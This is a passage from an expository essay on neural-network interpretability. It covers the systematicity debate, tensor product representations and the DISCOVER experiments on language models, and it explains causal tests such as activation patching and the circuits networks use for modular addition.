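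Two methods from October 2026 address the weakness of the one-pass encoder. They search for the best combination of items for each input instead of computing each item from a single weighted sum, so they can recover cases like the weak second feature in the plane. Choi and colleagues designed their method to reduce the disagreement between runs. Averaged over four small models, the directions in its dictionaries had a similarity of 0.84 between runs. That is 17.6 percent above the average for six older methods, but only 1.9 percent above the best of them. Choi and colleagues have not tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

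Vafaii and colleagues tested their method, BeFOND, on a layer of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, with dictionaries of up to 524,288 items. At the largest size, a single item could identify a known concept with an average accuracy of 78.9 percent, compared with 77.4 percent for the best older design they trained on the same data. They also tried to change one learned attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing its other attributes. BeFOND scored 0.827 on this test, and the best older design scored 0.748. BeFOND's scores kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the older designs mostly levelled off.

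Small improvements on such tests have not always meant much. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the field's standard tests and found that two of them could give a dictionary a lower score the longer it trained. Most of the others were noisier than people had assumed. The two on which BeFOND did best are among the steadier ones. On the same layer of the same model, Chanin found that a difference of about 0.004 on either test was too large to be chance variation between reruns. BeFOND leads by 0.015 and 0.079, so the progress is probably real. But Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries scored close to trained ones on tests of these kinds, so even a reliable score doesn't show that the items are the network's own.

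Searching for the best combination may also find features that the network can't use. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder in 2023 partly because they feared that stronger methods would recover features "which the model itself cannot access". A network's layers do roughly what a one-pass encoder does, and they don't search through combinations. If a search finds a weak feature that the next layer can't read, the feature is present in the vector only in the way that information about the weather is present in the background of a dog photograph, and it designates nothing relative to the layers that follow.

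## Finding how concepts are combined

Even a perfect dictionary of a network's concepts would not show a researcher how the network combines them. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" only as the sum of its directions for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", it would represent "dogs chase cats" the same way, because a sum ignores order. Language models rarely confuse these sentences, and they can also distinguish 4 − 7 from 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" from "if Q, then P". Their vectors must therefore encode more than which concepts are present.

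The binding problem is the question of how a network records which element goes with which position. Cognitive scientists first met it when thinking about the brain. In Newell and Simon's expressions, one token can lie next to another, but an activation vector has no place to put one concept beside another.

One solution that uses only addition is to give every pairing of a word with a position its own direction, such as cats-as-subject or cats-as-object. The two sentences would then have different sums. But a network with 50,000 words and 20 positions would need a million of these directions. It would also have to learn each one separately, since learning the direction for cats-as-subject wouldn't help it learn the one for cats-as-object.

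### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used this weakness to argue against neural networks as theories of the mind. They start from the difference between knowing a language and memorising a phrase book. A traveller can learn the foreign phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have this problem. If they understand "John loves the girl", they also understand "the girl loves John".

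Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity, and they argue that thought has it as well as language. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They would bet that most animals' thought is systematic too. An unsystematic animal might learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger than the square.

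Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by saying that the two thoughts are made of the same parts in different arrangements. A mind that has the parts and a way of arranging them can think both thoughts, but a mind with a separate feature for each pairing might be able to think only one. In a footnote, they consider a network with the features "John-agent" and "John-patient". They object that these features are no more closely related to each other than either is to "has-a-handle", so the network might well have both, but only by luck.

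Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that networks might still be useful, since neurons might implement a symbol system much as electronic circuits run LISP. They thought that the usual arguments for networks made sense only if networks were understood this way. *Systematicity redux*, a later article on the dispute, presents the challenge as a dilemma. A network theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought offers no alternative to symbols.

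The premise is less certain than the examples suggest. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that some critics found people less systematic than the argument requires. People, like language models, judge a logical argument partly by whether its conclusion fits what they know about the world. Still, almost everyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs", and any theory of how networks process language has to account for a similar ability in them.

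Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accept that networks are a theory of implementation, but deny that this makes them irrelevant to psychology. They argue that structure could not be the main point of disagreement, because researchers had already made numerous attempts to build networks with structured representations. For them, the main disagreement is over whether anyone can explain thinking without considering the hardware. One way to add two numbers is to keep moving 1 from the second to the first until the second reaches zero. Adding a million to a million that way takes a million steps. Most people do the sum in under a second, and by one common estimate their neurons have time for only about a hundred steps in a row. The hardware therefore limits which programs a mind could be running.

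Chater and Oaksford also argue that the implementation affects how a system fails. If a system stores each item under an arbitrary code, damage that corrupts the code loses the item. A damaged network that gives similar vectors to similar things may instead retrieve a related word, such as another fruit in place of "apricot". If they are right, someone who showed that a language model implements symbols would still have to study its vectors to predict its mistakes.

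Smolensky responded differently, by showing how a vector could have parts. In 1988 he wrote that it was "far from clear" whether connectionist models had enough computational power for high-level thinking. But by then he had already presented a method for encoding symbol structures in vectors, and he published a full account in 1990.

### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky's method, the tensor product representation, treats a structure as a set of fillers, each in a role. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object. Every filler and every role has its own vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, we multiply each number in f by each number in r and arrange the results in a grid, written f ⊗ r. The code for the whole structure is the sum of these grids:

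Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

Suppose cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Both sentences have the same verb, so we can leave it out. In the table, a slash separates the top row of each grid from the bottom row.

| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's grid | 1 0 / 0 0 | 0 0 / 1 0 |
| Object's grid | 0 0 / 0 1 | 0 1 / 0 0 |
| Sum | 1 0 / 0 1 | 0 1 / 1 0 |

The first sentence gives the identity matrix and the second its mirror image, so the codes differ even though both are built from the same vectors. To find who is chasing, we multiply each row of the matrix by the subject vector, number by number, and add up the products in each row. The first matrix gives (1, 0), which is cats, and the second gives (0, 1), which is dogs. Doing the same with the object vector gives the animal being chased.

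The multiplication is needed to preserve which role went with which filler. If we added each role vector to its filler instead, both sentences would come to (2, 2).

Recovery also works when the role vectors overlap, as they probably would in a trained network. If the object vector is (0.6, 0.8) instead, "cats chase dogs" gives the grid 1 0 / 0.6 0.8. Multiplying this by the subject vector gives (1, 0.6), which is cats plus 0.6 times dogs. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead gives exactly (1, 0), the vector for cats, because the dot product of (1, −0.75) with the subject vector is 1 and with the object vector is 0. Such a vector always exists unless one of the role vectors is a weighted sum of the others.

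Philosophers disagreed about whether this met the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists five network models proposed to meet it, and finds it generally unclear whether they do. In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the word JOHN is physically present in a written sentence about John, whereas in a tensor product only the total is present, so the parts can't cause anything. They added that even if a network can have such a code, nothing about networks makes them use it.

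The first objection seems too strong. A later layer can multiply the total by a role vector and act on the result, so what happens next does depend on the filler. By Newell's definition, the code designates the filler relative to that layer. The second objection is harder to answer with mathematics because it concerns networks whose codes nobody designed. In 1990 Smolensky thought the learning methods of the day were probably too weak for a network to learn to represent language. He expected that if one ever did, people would need an analysis like his to explain how.

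### Replacing a network's code with a formula

In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, used a method called DISCOVER to test whether a network's vectors are tensor products. If they are, a formula for tensor products should be able to replace the part of the network that produces them.

McCoy and colleagues' first example is a small recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time. It reverses a list of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. An encoder turns the list into one vector, and a decoder produces the reversed list from that vector alone. The researchers trained ten copies, and all ten reversed every list in a test set not used in training. The vector must therefore record which letters are in the list and their positions.

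The researchers then trained a second model that can produce only vectors of the form

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The table of numbers W and the constant b resize the grid and can rotate or stretch it. Training adjusts W, b and the vectors for the letters and roles until the results are as close as possible to the encoder's vectors. The original decoder then receives the formula's vector in place of the encoder's, and its answer counts as correct only if every letter is right. The decoder was not trained on the formula's vectors, so it can succeed only if they are close to those it normally receives.

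W also shows why nobody would notice such a code by looking at it. If A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, the pair CA could be the vector (3, 1), which anyone can read. After W rotates and stretches the space, the same pair might be (−0.4, 2.9). A person would see no pattern in those numbers, but a layer of the network can undo W with a single multiplication.

The experimenters have to say what the roles are. They tried five schemes, which assign these roles to the letters of Q M Z C:

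| Scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right (place from the start) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Right-to-left (place from the end) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bidirectional (letters before, letters after) | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Wickelroles (the neighbours) | start and M | Q and Z | M and C | Z and end |
| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present |

Bag-of-words is the baseline because it represents which letters are present but not their order. Wickelroles are the roles Rumelhart and McClelland used in their past-tense network.

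With bidirectional roles, the formula could replace the encoder with at least 99.98 percent accuracy in all ten networks. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, which makes sense for a network that reverses lists, and left-to-right roles did poorly. Bag-of-words had to fail because it doesn't record the order of the items.

The poor results for some schemes are part of the evidence because they show that the method can fail. The formula is also much more rigid than an ordinary network, because its vectors must satisfy equations that a network's vectors need not. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z.

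McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four types of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. With bidirectional roles, average accuracy was 0.973 in one of the twelve combinations and above 0.99 in the rest. Wickelroles did worse every time, even though there are 729 of them and only 21 bidirectional roles, so bidirectional roles didn't succeed simply by having more numbers to adjust. When the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter, bag-of-words did reasonably well too. Networks seem to encode structure mainly when their task requires it.

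If DISCOVER gets a good result, that is good evidence that a network's code has fillers and roles, but weaker evidence about which ones. Bidirectional roles contain all the information in left-to-right roles, so they would also fit a network that counted only from the left. Several other proposed ways of binding items in vectors are special cases of the same formula, and DISCOVER can't tell them apart.

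### From lists of letters to language models

Each layer of a language model produces a vector for every word or word fragment, but no single vector for the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the full stop's vector might summarize the sentence before it, since the full stop is the first position where the model has processed the whole sentence. They examined five layers in each of seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS 20B.

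To check the guess, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the text from the full stop's vector. The network was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It usually got more than 85 percent of word lists exactly right, and more than half of a set of complicated sentences.

A vector computed with the tensor product formula then replaced the full stop's own vector. The simple sentences were still reconstructed perfectly. For lists, the formula with bidirectional roles did about as well as the model's own vectors. For complicated sentences it did better, often much better. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy rose from 0.71 with the model's own vectors to 0.96 with the formula's.

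McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the model's code is a noisy version of a tensor product, and that the formula removes the noise. That is plausible, but the formula also has the advantage of computing its vector from the actual words of the sentence, so it can restore a word that the model's vector has lost. The result does show that the reconstructing network, which was trained only on the model's own vectors, relied on a structure that the formula reproduces.

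The best roles for complicated sentences gave each word's position counted from both ends of the sentence. They worked much better than grammatical roles such as "subject noun", even when the researchers trained the reconstructing network to produce a grammatical diagram. At least at the full stop, the models seem to store word order more than grammar.

This experiment leaves open whether the language model uses any of it, because the network that read the vectors was a new one. For a more direct test, McCoy and colleagues took GPT-OSS and let it answer for itself. They chose six tasks from four areas where people have long used symbols:

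- Arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3.
- Logic, in the form of syllogisms about, say, gamblers and painters.
- Short Python programs that change a list of letters.
- Three exercises in English grammar, which were to make a sentence passive, change its tense or turn it into a question.

GPT-OSS got 76 percent of the syllogisms right, 94 percent of the passives, and more than 96 percent of everything else. The researchers then replaced the model's vectors for the changing part of the input with vectors from the formula in all 25 layers. The model produced its answer using only these and its normal vectors for the fixed instructions.

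The best scheme used roles designed for each task and assumed that every word's vector also contains the words before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "poet" would include "spy" in the role of subject noun relative to the object noun's position. With this scheme, the model did almost as well as with its own vectors. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector contained only its own word did worse.

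This is a strong result because every vector that distinguished one question from another came from an equation. But the researchers wrote the rules that assign roles to words, using what they knew about grammar, logic and Python. They also chose tasks that a short conventional program could do perfectly. Anyone applying the method to a model's advice about a divorce would first have to define the roles in such a conversation.

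### Moving a word without changing the text

If a code is a sum of parts, anyone who has the formula can replace one part with another. To change "popular" from describing the object of a sentence to describing its subject, McCoy and colleagues subtract the formula's vector for "popular" as an object adjective and add its vector for "popular" as a subject adjective. The input text stays the same, but the model should answer as if the word had moved. The edit changes every number in the code by a precise amount, so no single unit needs to stand for the word.

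Such edits nearly always worked in the small networks. In GPT-OSS, the researchers tried 31 kinds of edit, with an average accuracy of 90.3 percent. For example, the model normally answers −14 when given −2 + 3 × −4. After an edit that replaces 3 with 8, it should answer −34, and edits of that kind worked 97.8 percent of the time. Moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98.0 percent of the time, and moving a whole prepositional phrase, such as "near the garden", worked 89.2 percent of the time.

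These edits answer much of Fodor and McLaughlin's first objection. The part of a vector that encodes "popular" as an object adjective doesn't exist separately anywhere in the machine, yet changing it has the specific effect one would expect from changing a word in a sentence.

Word order is a possible rival explanation, because moving an adjective also moves it along the sentence. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences:

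- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth place to eighth. But the tutor is part of a phrase describing the subject in the first sentence and is the object in the second. If only word order mattered, the edit designed for one sentence would work equally well on the other. With prepositional phrases like these, the edit designed for the other sentence succeeded at most 7 percent of the time, and the correct edit succeeded at least 94 percent of the time. With relative clauses, such as "who the professor stops", the wrong edit succeeded up to 61 percent of the time. The model's encoding is therefore partly grammatical, but it depends more on word order in some constructions than in others.

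The researchers also tried editing only the vector of the word being changed, not those of later words. This worked almost as well for replacing one word with another, but much less well for moving a word to a new role. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly in one vector and spreads information about structure over many.

### Combinations the formula had not met

None of these results rules out the kind of network in Fodor and Pylyshyn's footnote. If a network had an unrelated direction for every pairing of a word with a role, DISCOVER could memorise the directions and still replace and edit vectors successfully. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this by building such a network. The formula imitated the network well on pairings from its training data but failed completely on new ones.

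So they withheld some pairings while training the formula. For example, the training lists might have the letter C in every position except the third, and the formula would then have to produce the vector for a list with C in the third position. It can do so only if the network encodes C in much the same way in every position, and encodes the third position in much the same way for every letter.

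We can judge the formula's success by comparing it with guessing. Suppose a list contains three pairings that are new to the formula. At best, a method that learned nothing general could place the familiar letters and guess the order of the other three in the remaining places. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, so it would be right one time in six. With n new pairings the chance is 1/n!, which is less than 1 percent for five.

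The formula clearly beat this baseline in almost every small network, in all seven language models, and in all of GPT-OSS's six tasks except arithmetic. In a preliminary check with two new pairings, the arithmetic formula scored 43 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. Perhaps the model encodes numbers differently, or perhaps the researchers chose the wrong roles for them.

In the language models, the formula's success depended on a change to its training. When the vectors for fillers and roles are long enough, the formula can learn a separate code for every pairing, and it tends to do so. McCoy and colleagues therefore added a penalty that encourages it to use fewer dimensions. In three models they checked, accuracy on examples with five new pairings was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. The penalty changes only the formula, not the language model, so it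 can help the formula find a regularity in the model's vectors but can't create one there.

In this experiment, only the formula lacked those pairings. The language models had presumably been trained on most of the words in most positions. A network can have a systematic code for the combinations in its training data and still fail on new ones. Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may shape only the combinations that occur in it. A network that looks up a stored vector for each word might learn vectors in which king − man + woman is close to queen, but if "queen" were missing from its training data, its vector for "queen" would be random.

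Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why systematicity is no accident, but in a network trained from scratch it still seems to depend on the training examples. Griffiths and colleagues describe networks that become much better at new combinations after training on a long series of small problems that each require combining familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. This counts as an explanation only if one accepts that an explanation can come from learning, and not just from a mind's architecture.

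### Tags and variables

A model can also keep track of combinations by tagging items that belong together. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that when a text mentions a green square and a blue circle, the model attaches one vector, which they call a binding ID, to both "green" and "square", and a different one to both "blue" and "circle". To answer a question about the square's colour, the model can look for the colour with the matching tag. Swapping the tags of the two colours should therefore make the model answer that the square is blue. Feng and Steinhardt showed that the model relies on the tags by changing its activations. They found this mechanism in every large enough model of the two families they tested, Pythia and LLaMA.

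The model can add a tag to an item, whereas a tensor product requires multiplication. Adding is enough here because "square" and "circle" each have their own vector, so it is clear which tag belongs to which word. The (2, 2) problem arises only when several tagged items go into one sum. A model could therefore use both methods, with tags linking vectors at different places in the text and tensor products packing several items into a single vector.

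Tags are a little like the names in a LISP program, which are arbitrary labels that the machine can reuse, but tags are not fully discrete. Feng and Steinhardt report that they lie in a continuous space, and that the model has more trouble distinguishing tags that are close together. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that much of the code is the order of mention. In a text that puts coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, a small part of the activation space records whether an item came first, second or third, and changing that part changes which object the model assigns to which box.

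Formulas and tags describe how a model stores combinations, but a symbol system also has to operate on them. DISCOVER leaves open how a network builds its code and what later layers do with it. Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues described a possible answer for one kind of problem in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models patterns to continue, such as "lamp shoe lamp, tree door …", where the right answer is "tree". Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. In the early layers, certain heads replace the words with abstract variables, so that "lamp shoe lamp" becomes something like A B A. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of variables, and heads in later layers look up the word that the next variable stands for.

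This is closer to Newell and Simon's picture than anything in the tensor product results, because the last step uses a pattern to retrieve a value stored elsewhere. But the patterns are very simple, and Griffiths and colleagues warn that such mechanisms are often brittle. Researchers found one that identifies who receives the drink in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to …", but it breaks down after small changes to the sentence's grammar.

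### Implementing, eliminating or approximating symbols

The experiments on GPT-OSS pose a problem for eliminativists, who hold that neural networks have made symbols unnecessary and that symbolic theories are at best rough summaries of what a network does. Eliminativists can point out that engineers built today's models without putting symbols or grammar into them. But if fillers and roles were only a loose description, it would be hard to explain why replacing the model's vectors with a formula built from them reduces accuracy so little, or why moving one filler to another role changes the answer in the right way.

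Implementationalists such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, who said that a network could be systematic only by implementing a symbol system, can cite these results as support. McCoy and colleagues found symbolic structure in networks that nobody had designed to have it, which is also roughly what Newell and Simon predicted an investigator would find. But a symbol system needs symbolic processes as well as symbolic codes. Derthick and Plaut's test was whether the machine's operations act on the same items that carry meaning, and nobody has yet shown that they do for most of what GPT-OSS does with its fillers and roles.

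McCoy and colleagues prefer a position between these two, which they call limitivism and trace to Smolensky's 1988 work. On this view, networks approach symbol systems under ideal conditions but only approximate them in practice. As evidence, they cite the average accuracy of their edits, 0.903. That is high enough to show that the model depends on something like these symbols, but too low for a system that treats them the way a LISP program would.

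The missing tenth is weak evidence on its own, though. People made up the roles in the formula, and if GPT-OSS used slightly different ones, edits would sometimes fail even if the model were perfectly symbolic. The reconstruction of complicated sentences is better evidence for limitivism, because the formula did better there than the model's own vectors, as we would expect if it were a clean version of a noisy code.

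Griffiths and colleagues, writing a year before the DISCOVER results on language models, argue that symbolic theories may describe only the problem a system solves, not the steps by which it solves it. They take this distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. Logic might describe the correct answers to a problem without describing anything in the mind that solves it, just as a soap film settles into the surface with the least area without calculating it. For decades, psychologists took people's ability to combine ideas and produce new sentences as evidence that the mind works by manipulating symbols. Networks can now do these things too. In one study, about 67 percent of the sentences GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. The behaviour alone is therefore no longer evidence of symbols inside the system.

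This is a good argument against inferring symbols from behaviour alone, but the later experiments also replace and edit the internal states. Griffiths and colleagues had allowed that a better understanding of how networks work might show that they implement symbol systems, and expected the truth to lie somewhere between implementing symbols and doing without them. McCoy is an author of both papers, which are compatible if the internal symbols turn out to be approximate.

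Their argument still has force on two points. First, every one of these networks learned from material that symbolic systems had produced, including language, computer code and lists generated by rules. The structure inside the networks may be copied from that data, and would then tell us little about whether intelligence requires symbols. Second, DISCOVER succeeded only on tasks that rules describe completely. Much of ordinary language can't be described that way, and deviations from symbolic structure may make the networks better at handling it than any program of rules.

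Limitivism is also not yet specific enough to refute. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether networks approach symbol systems with more training, greater size, more precise arithmetic or something else. If networks approach them with greater size, for example, edits like those McCoy and colleagues made should fail less often in larger models of the same family.

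## Testing whether the network uses what was found

A researcher who finds a concept in a network's activations still has to test whether the network uses it. Designation in Newell's sense requires that a pattern depend on the thing it designates and that a later process respond to the pattern. Probes and dictionaries give evidence about the first requirement. To test the second, researchers change the pattern while the network is running and see whether the output changes.

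### Copying a state from one run into another

The crudest way to change a pattern is to delete it by setting its activations to zero. But if those units are rarely zero, the network may fail because its state is unusual rather than because it has lost information. Activation patching reduces this risk by replacing the activations with ones the network produced for another input.

Suppose a language model continues "The key near the door" with "is" and "The keys near the door" with "are". A researcher runs the model on the plural sentence and saves the vector one layer produces at "keys". She then runs it on the singular sentence, replaces the same layer's vector at "key" with the saved one, and runs the remaining layers. If the model now predicts "are", the later layers must be using something in that vector. By repeating this at every layer and word, she can trace where the information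 goes.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that an effect may come from the intervention procedure itself. A patched run combines a vector from one sentence with vectors from another, a combination that may never occur in ordinary use.

Patching also does not show what the vector normally depends on. The model may have switched to "are" because the vector at "keys" records a plural subject, or because it records a word ending in "s". The result would be the same in both cases, since the researcher set the vector by hand. To distinguish them, she would have to vary the input, for instance by taking the vector from "children" or "bus".

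### Predicting the result of a swap

Patching shows that a state affects the network's output. A stricter test, the interchange intervention, checks whether that effect matches a particular algorithm's. Researchers give a variable in the algorithm, and the corresponding state in the network, the value it would have had for a different input, then compare the results.

A program can add three numbers by first computing S = a + b and then returning S + c. Given (1, 2, 3), it sets S to 3 and returns 6. Given (4, 5, 6), it sets S to 9. If we run it on (1, 2, 3) again but replace S with 9, it returns 9 + 3 = 12, which isn't the correct total for either input. Now suppose a network also adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks she knows which of its activations hold S. She runs it on (1, 2, 3) and replaces those activations with the ones from its run on (4, 5, 6). If she is right, the network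 should output 12.

Unfortunately, it would also answer 12 if the activations held a + c or b + c. This pair of inputs can't distinguish the three possibilities, but replacing (4, 5, 6) with (4, 6, 8) can:

| What the inserted activations hold | Answer after inserting from (4, 5, 6) | Answer after inserting from (4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
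| a + c | 12 | 14 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| The whole total | 15 | 18 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if it predicts the network's answer after every matching intervention.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose that this relation is what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. Testing for the relation covers part of what simple patching leaves out, because each inserted state comes from a real input and the prediction depends on what that input was. But Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings. A perfect score can show that some activations work as a + b if the inputs stand for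 numbers, but it can't show why the inputs stand for numbers, or why a photograph's pixels stand for a dog.

### Finding where a variable is

In a trained network, S is unlikely to have units of its own. Suppose a layer has two units, and it encodes S along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and c along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). For (1, 2, 3), where S and c are both 3, the layer's vector is (−0.6, 4.2). For (4, 5, 6), it is (0.6, 10.8). The later layers add the amounts along the two directions to get the total. Copying only the first unit from the (4, 5, 6) run into the (1, 2, 3) run changes the output to 5.76, and copying only the second changes it to 15.24. If we copy the amount along (0.6, 0.8), the vector becomes (3, 9) and the network outputs 12.

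Researchers usually don't know the direction in advance, so they learn it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the standard method, distributed alignment search:

1. Choose a layer, decide how many dimensions to allow for S, and start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activation space.
2. Run the network on two inputs and rotate both activation vectors. Copy the numbers reserved for S from one rotated vector into the other, then rotate the result back.
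3. Let the later layers finish, and compare their answer with the algorithm's prediction.
4. Adjust the rotation to make the predicted answer more likely, leaving the network's own weights alone. Repeat for many pairs, then measure the accuracy on pairs that played no part in the training.

The rotation is an alignment map, a function that translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. When McCoy and colleagues edited GPT-OSS, they also tested predictions about what a change would do, but they located each word with a tensor product formula.

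Researchers have used distributed alignment search on a task that some psychologists thought required symbols. Given two pairs of objects, the network must answer yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and no if they match within only one. Geiger and colleagues report that a trained network could do this for objects that were not in its training data. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. No group of individual units corresponded to those intermediate results, but after a rotation of the layer, the algorithm predicted what the network would do.

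### A network that adds on a circle

In each of these examples, someone proposed an algorithm that a person might write. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, instead started from a trained network and worked out an algorithm that few programmers would have chosen. The network did modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 4 is 2. Its sums wrapped around at 113 instead of 12, so 100 + 20 was 7.

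The network was a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with only one layer of four attention heads and 512 units. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

The network represents each number as an angle. For some whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The number a then becomes a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding 113 to a moves the point through k full turns and back to where it started, so 120 and 7 are the same point, and the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113. To add two numbers, it multiplies their coordinates together in the combinations that students learn in trigonometry:

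cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, it then multiplies these two results by numbers fixed for that c and adds the products, which gives a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 only for the correct answer.

With a single circle, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. When k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 8 × 14 is 112, just short of 113. The network uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the same wrong answer, the five cosines are 0.998, −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418. If all five count equally, the wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total and the right one scores 5.

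Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. If it is right, the final step should read ten quantities from the 512 units, a sine and a cosine for each of the five circles. They found a direction for each quantity, and the predicted formulas explained between 93 and 98 percent of the variation along each direction. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 percent of the variation in the final scores.

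They also found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced its loss by 70 percent. When they removed the ten directions from the units' activations, the network did worse than random guessing. Replacing 433 of the 512 units with simple formulas in sines and cosines left its accuracy unchanged.

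A programmer would solve this problem with one variable for the sum and one line of code that takes the remainder. The network contains no such variable. It multiplies and adds quantities that vary smoothly, so it counts as numerical however one separates symbols from signals. Yet Nanda and colleagues could say what each important quantity is and how the network uses it. The network is therefore a counterexample to the claim that nobody can understand a system that computes with numbers instead of symbols.

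Part of its code is also as arbitrary as a name. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies in a similar network to its random starting weights. A network that started with different weights might use 9 and 30 instead of 14 and 35.

The network is very small and has one narrow task, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work. Trigonometry also already had the terms needed to describe what the network was doing. If the network had used functions that nobody had studied, the same experiments would have been possible, but the researchers would have had much more difficulty knowing what to look for.

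### One task, perhaps two algorithms

The account also doesn't necessarily apply to other networks that add. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on a clock with 59 hours. A network with ordinary attention seemed to use the method just described, which they call the Clock. Another, whose attention they fixed so that it could not vary with the input, seemed to use a different method, which they call the Pizza.

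In the Pizza method, the network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the average of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The average of 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite 2. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and every other pair that does so has its average on the same line through the centre. So the network can find the sum from the line the average is on. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 5 and 11, because their average is the centre, which is on every line. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently.

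Unlike the Clock method, the Pizza method should make a network less confident when the two numbers are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues found this drop in confidence in the network with fixed attention. When they isolated single circles in that network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in its output scores, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock formula.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they examined hundreds of trained networks, as well as the two that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the units by frequency and looked at each group's inputs. In both kinds of network, the inputs formed a filled disc, as averaging would produce, rather than the Clock's bare circle. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does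 not occur naturally in practice". An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), describes all these networks as approximating a single method based on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders.

Everyone in this dispute can inspect every weight, but they still disagree, partly about what happens at one stage of the calculation and partly about how much two algorithms can differ in detail and still count as the same. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, even the field's standard example of a full explanation of a network needed a significant correction.

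### When the map does the work

Under the general definition, an alignment map can be a rotation or any other function that maps different vectors to different outputs, so that the mapping can be undone. The more complicated the function, the greater the risk that it performs a step the network doesn't.

Geiger and colleagues discuss a circuit in which this happens. It solves the task with two pairs of objects and stores two bits, D₁ and D₂. D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four objects. The circuit outputs D₂ without using D₁, so it never compares one pair's result with the other's.

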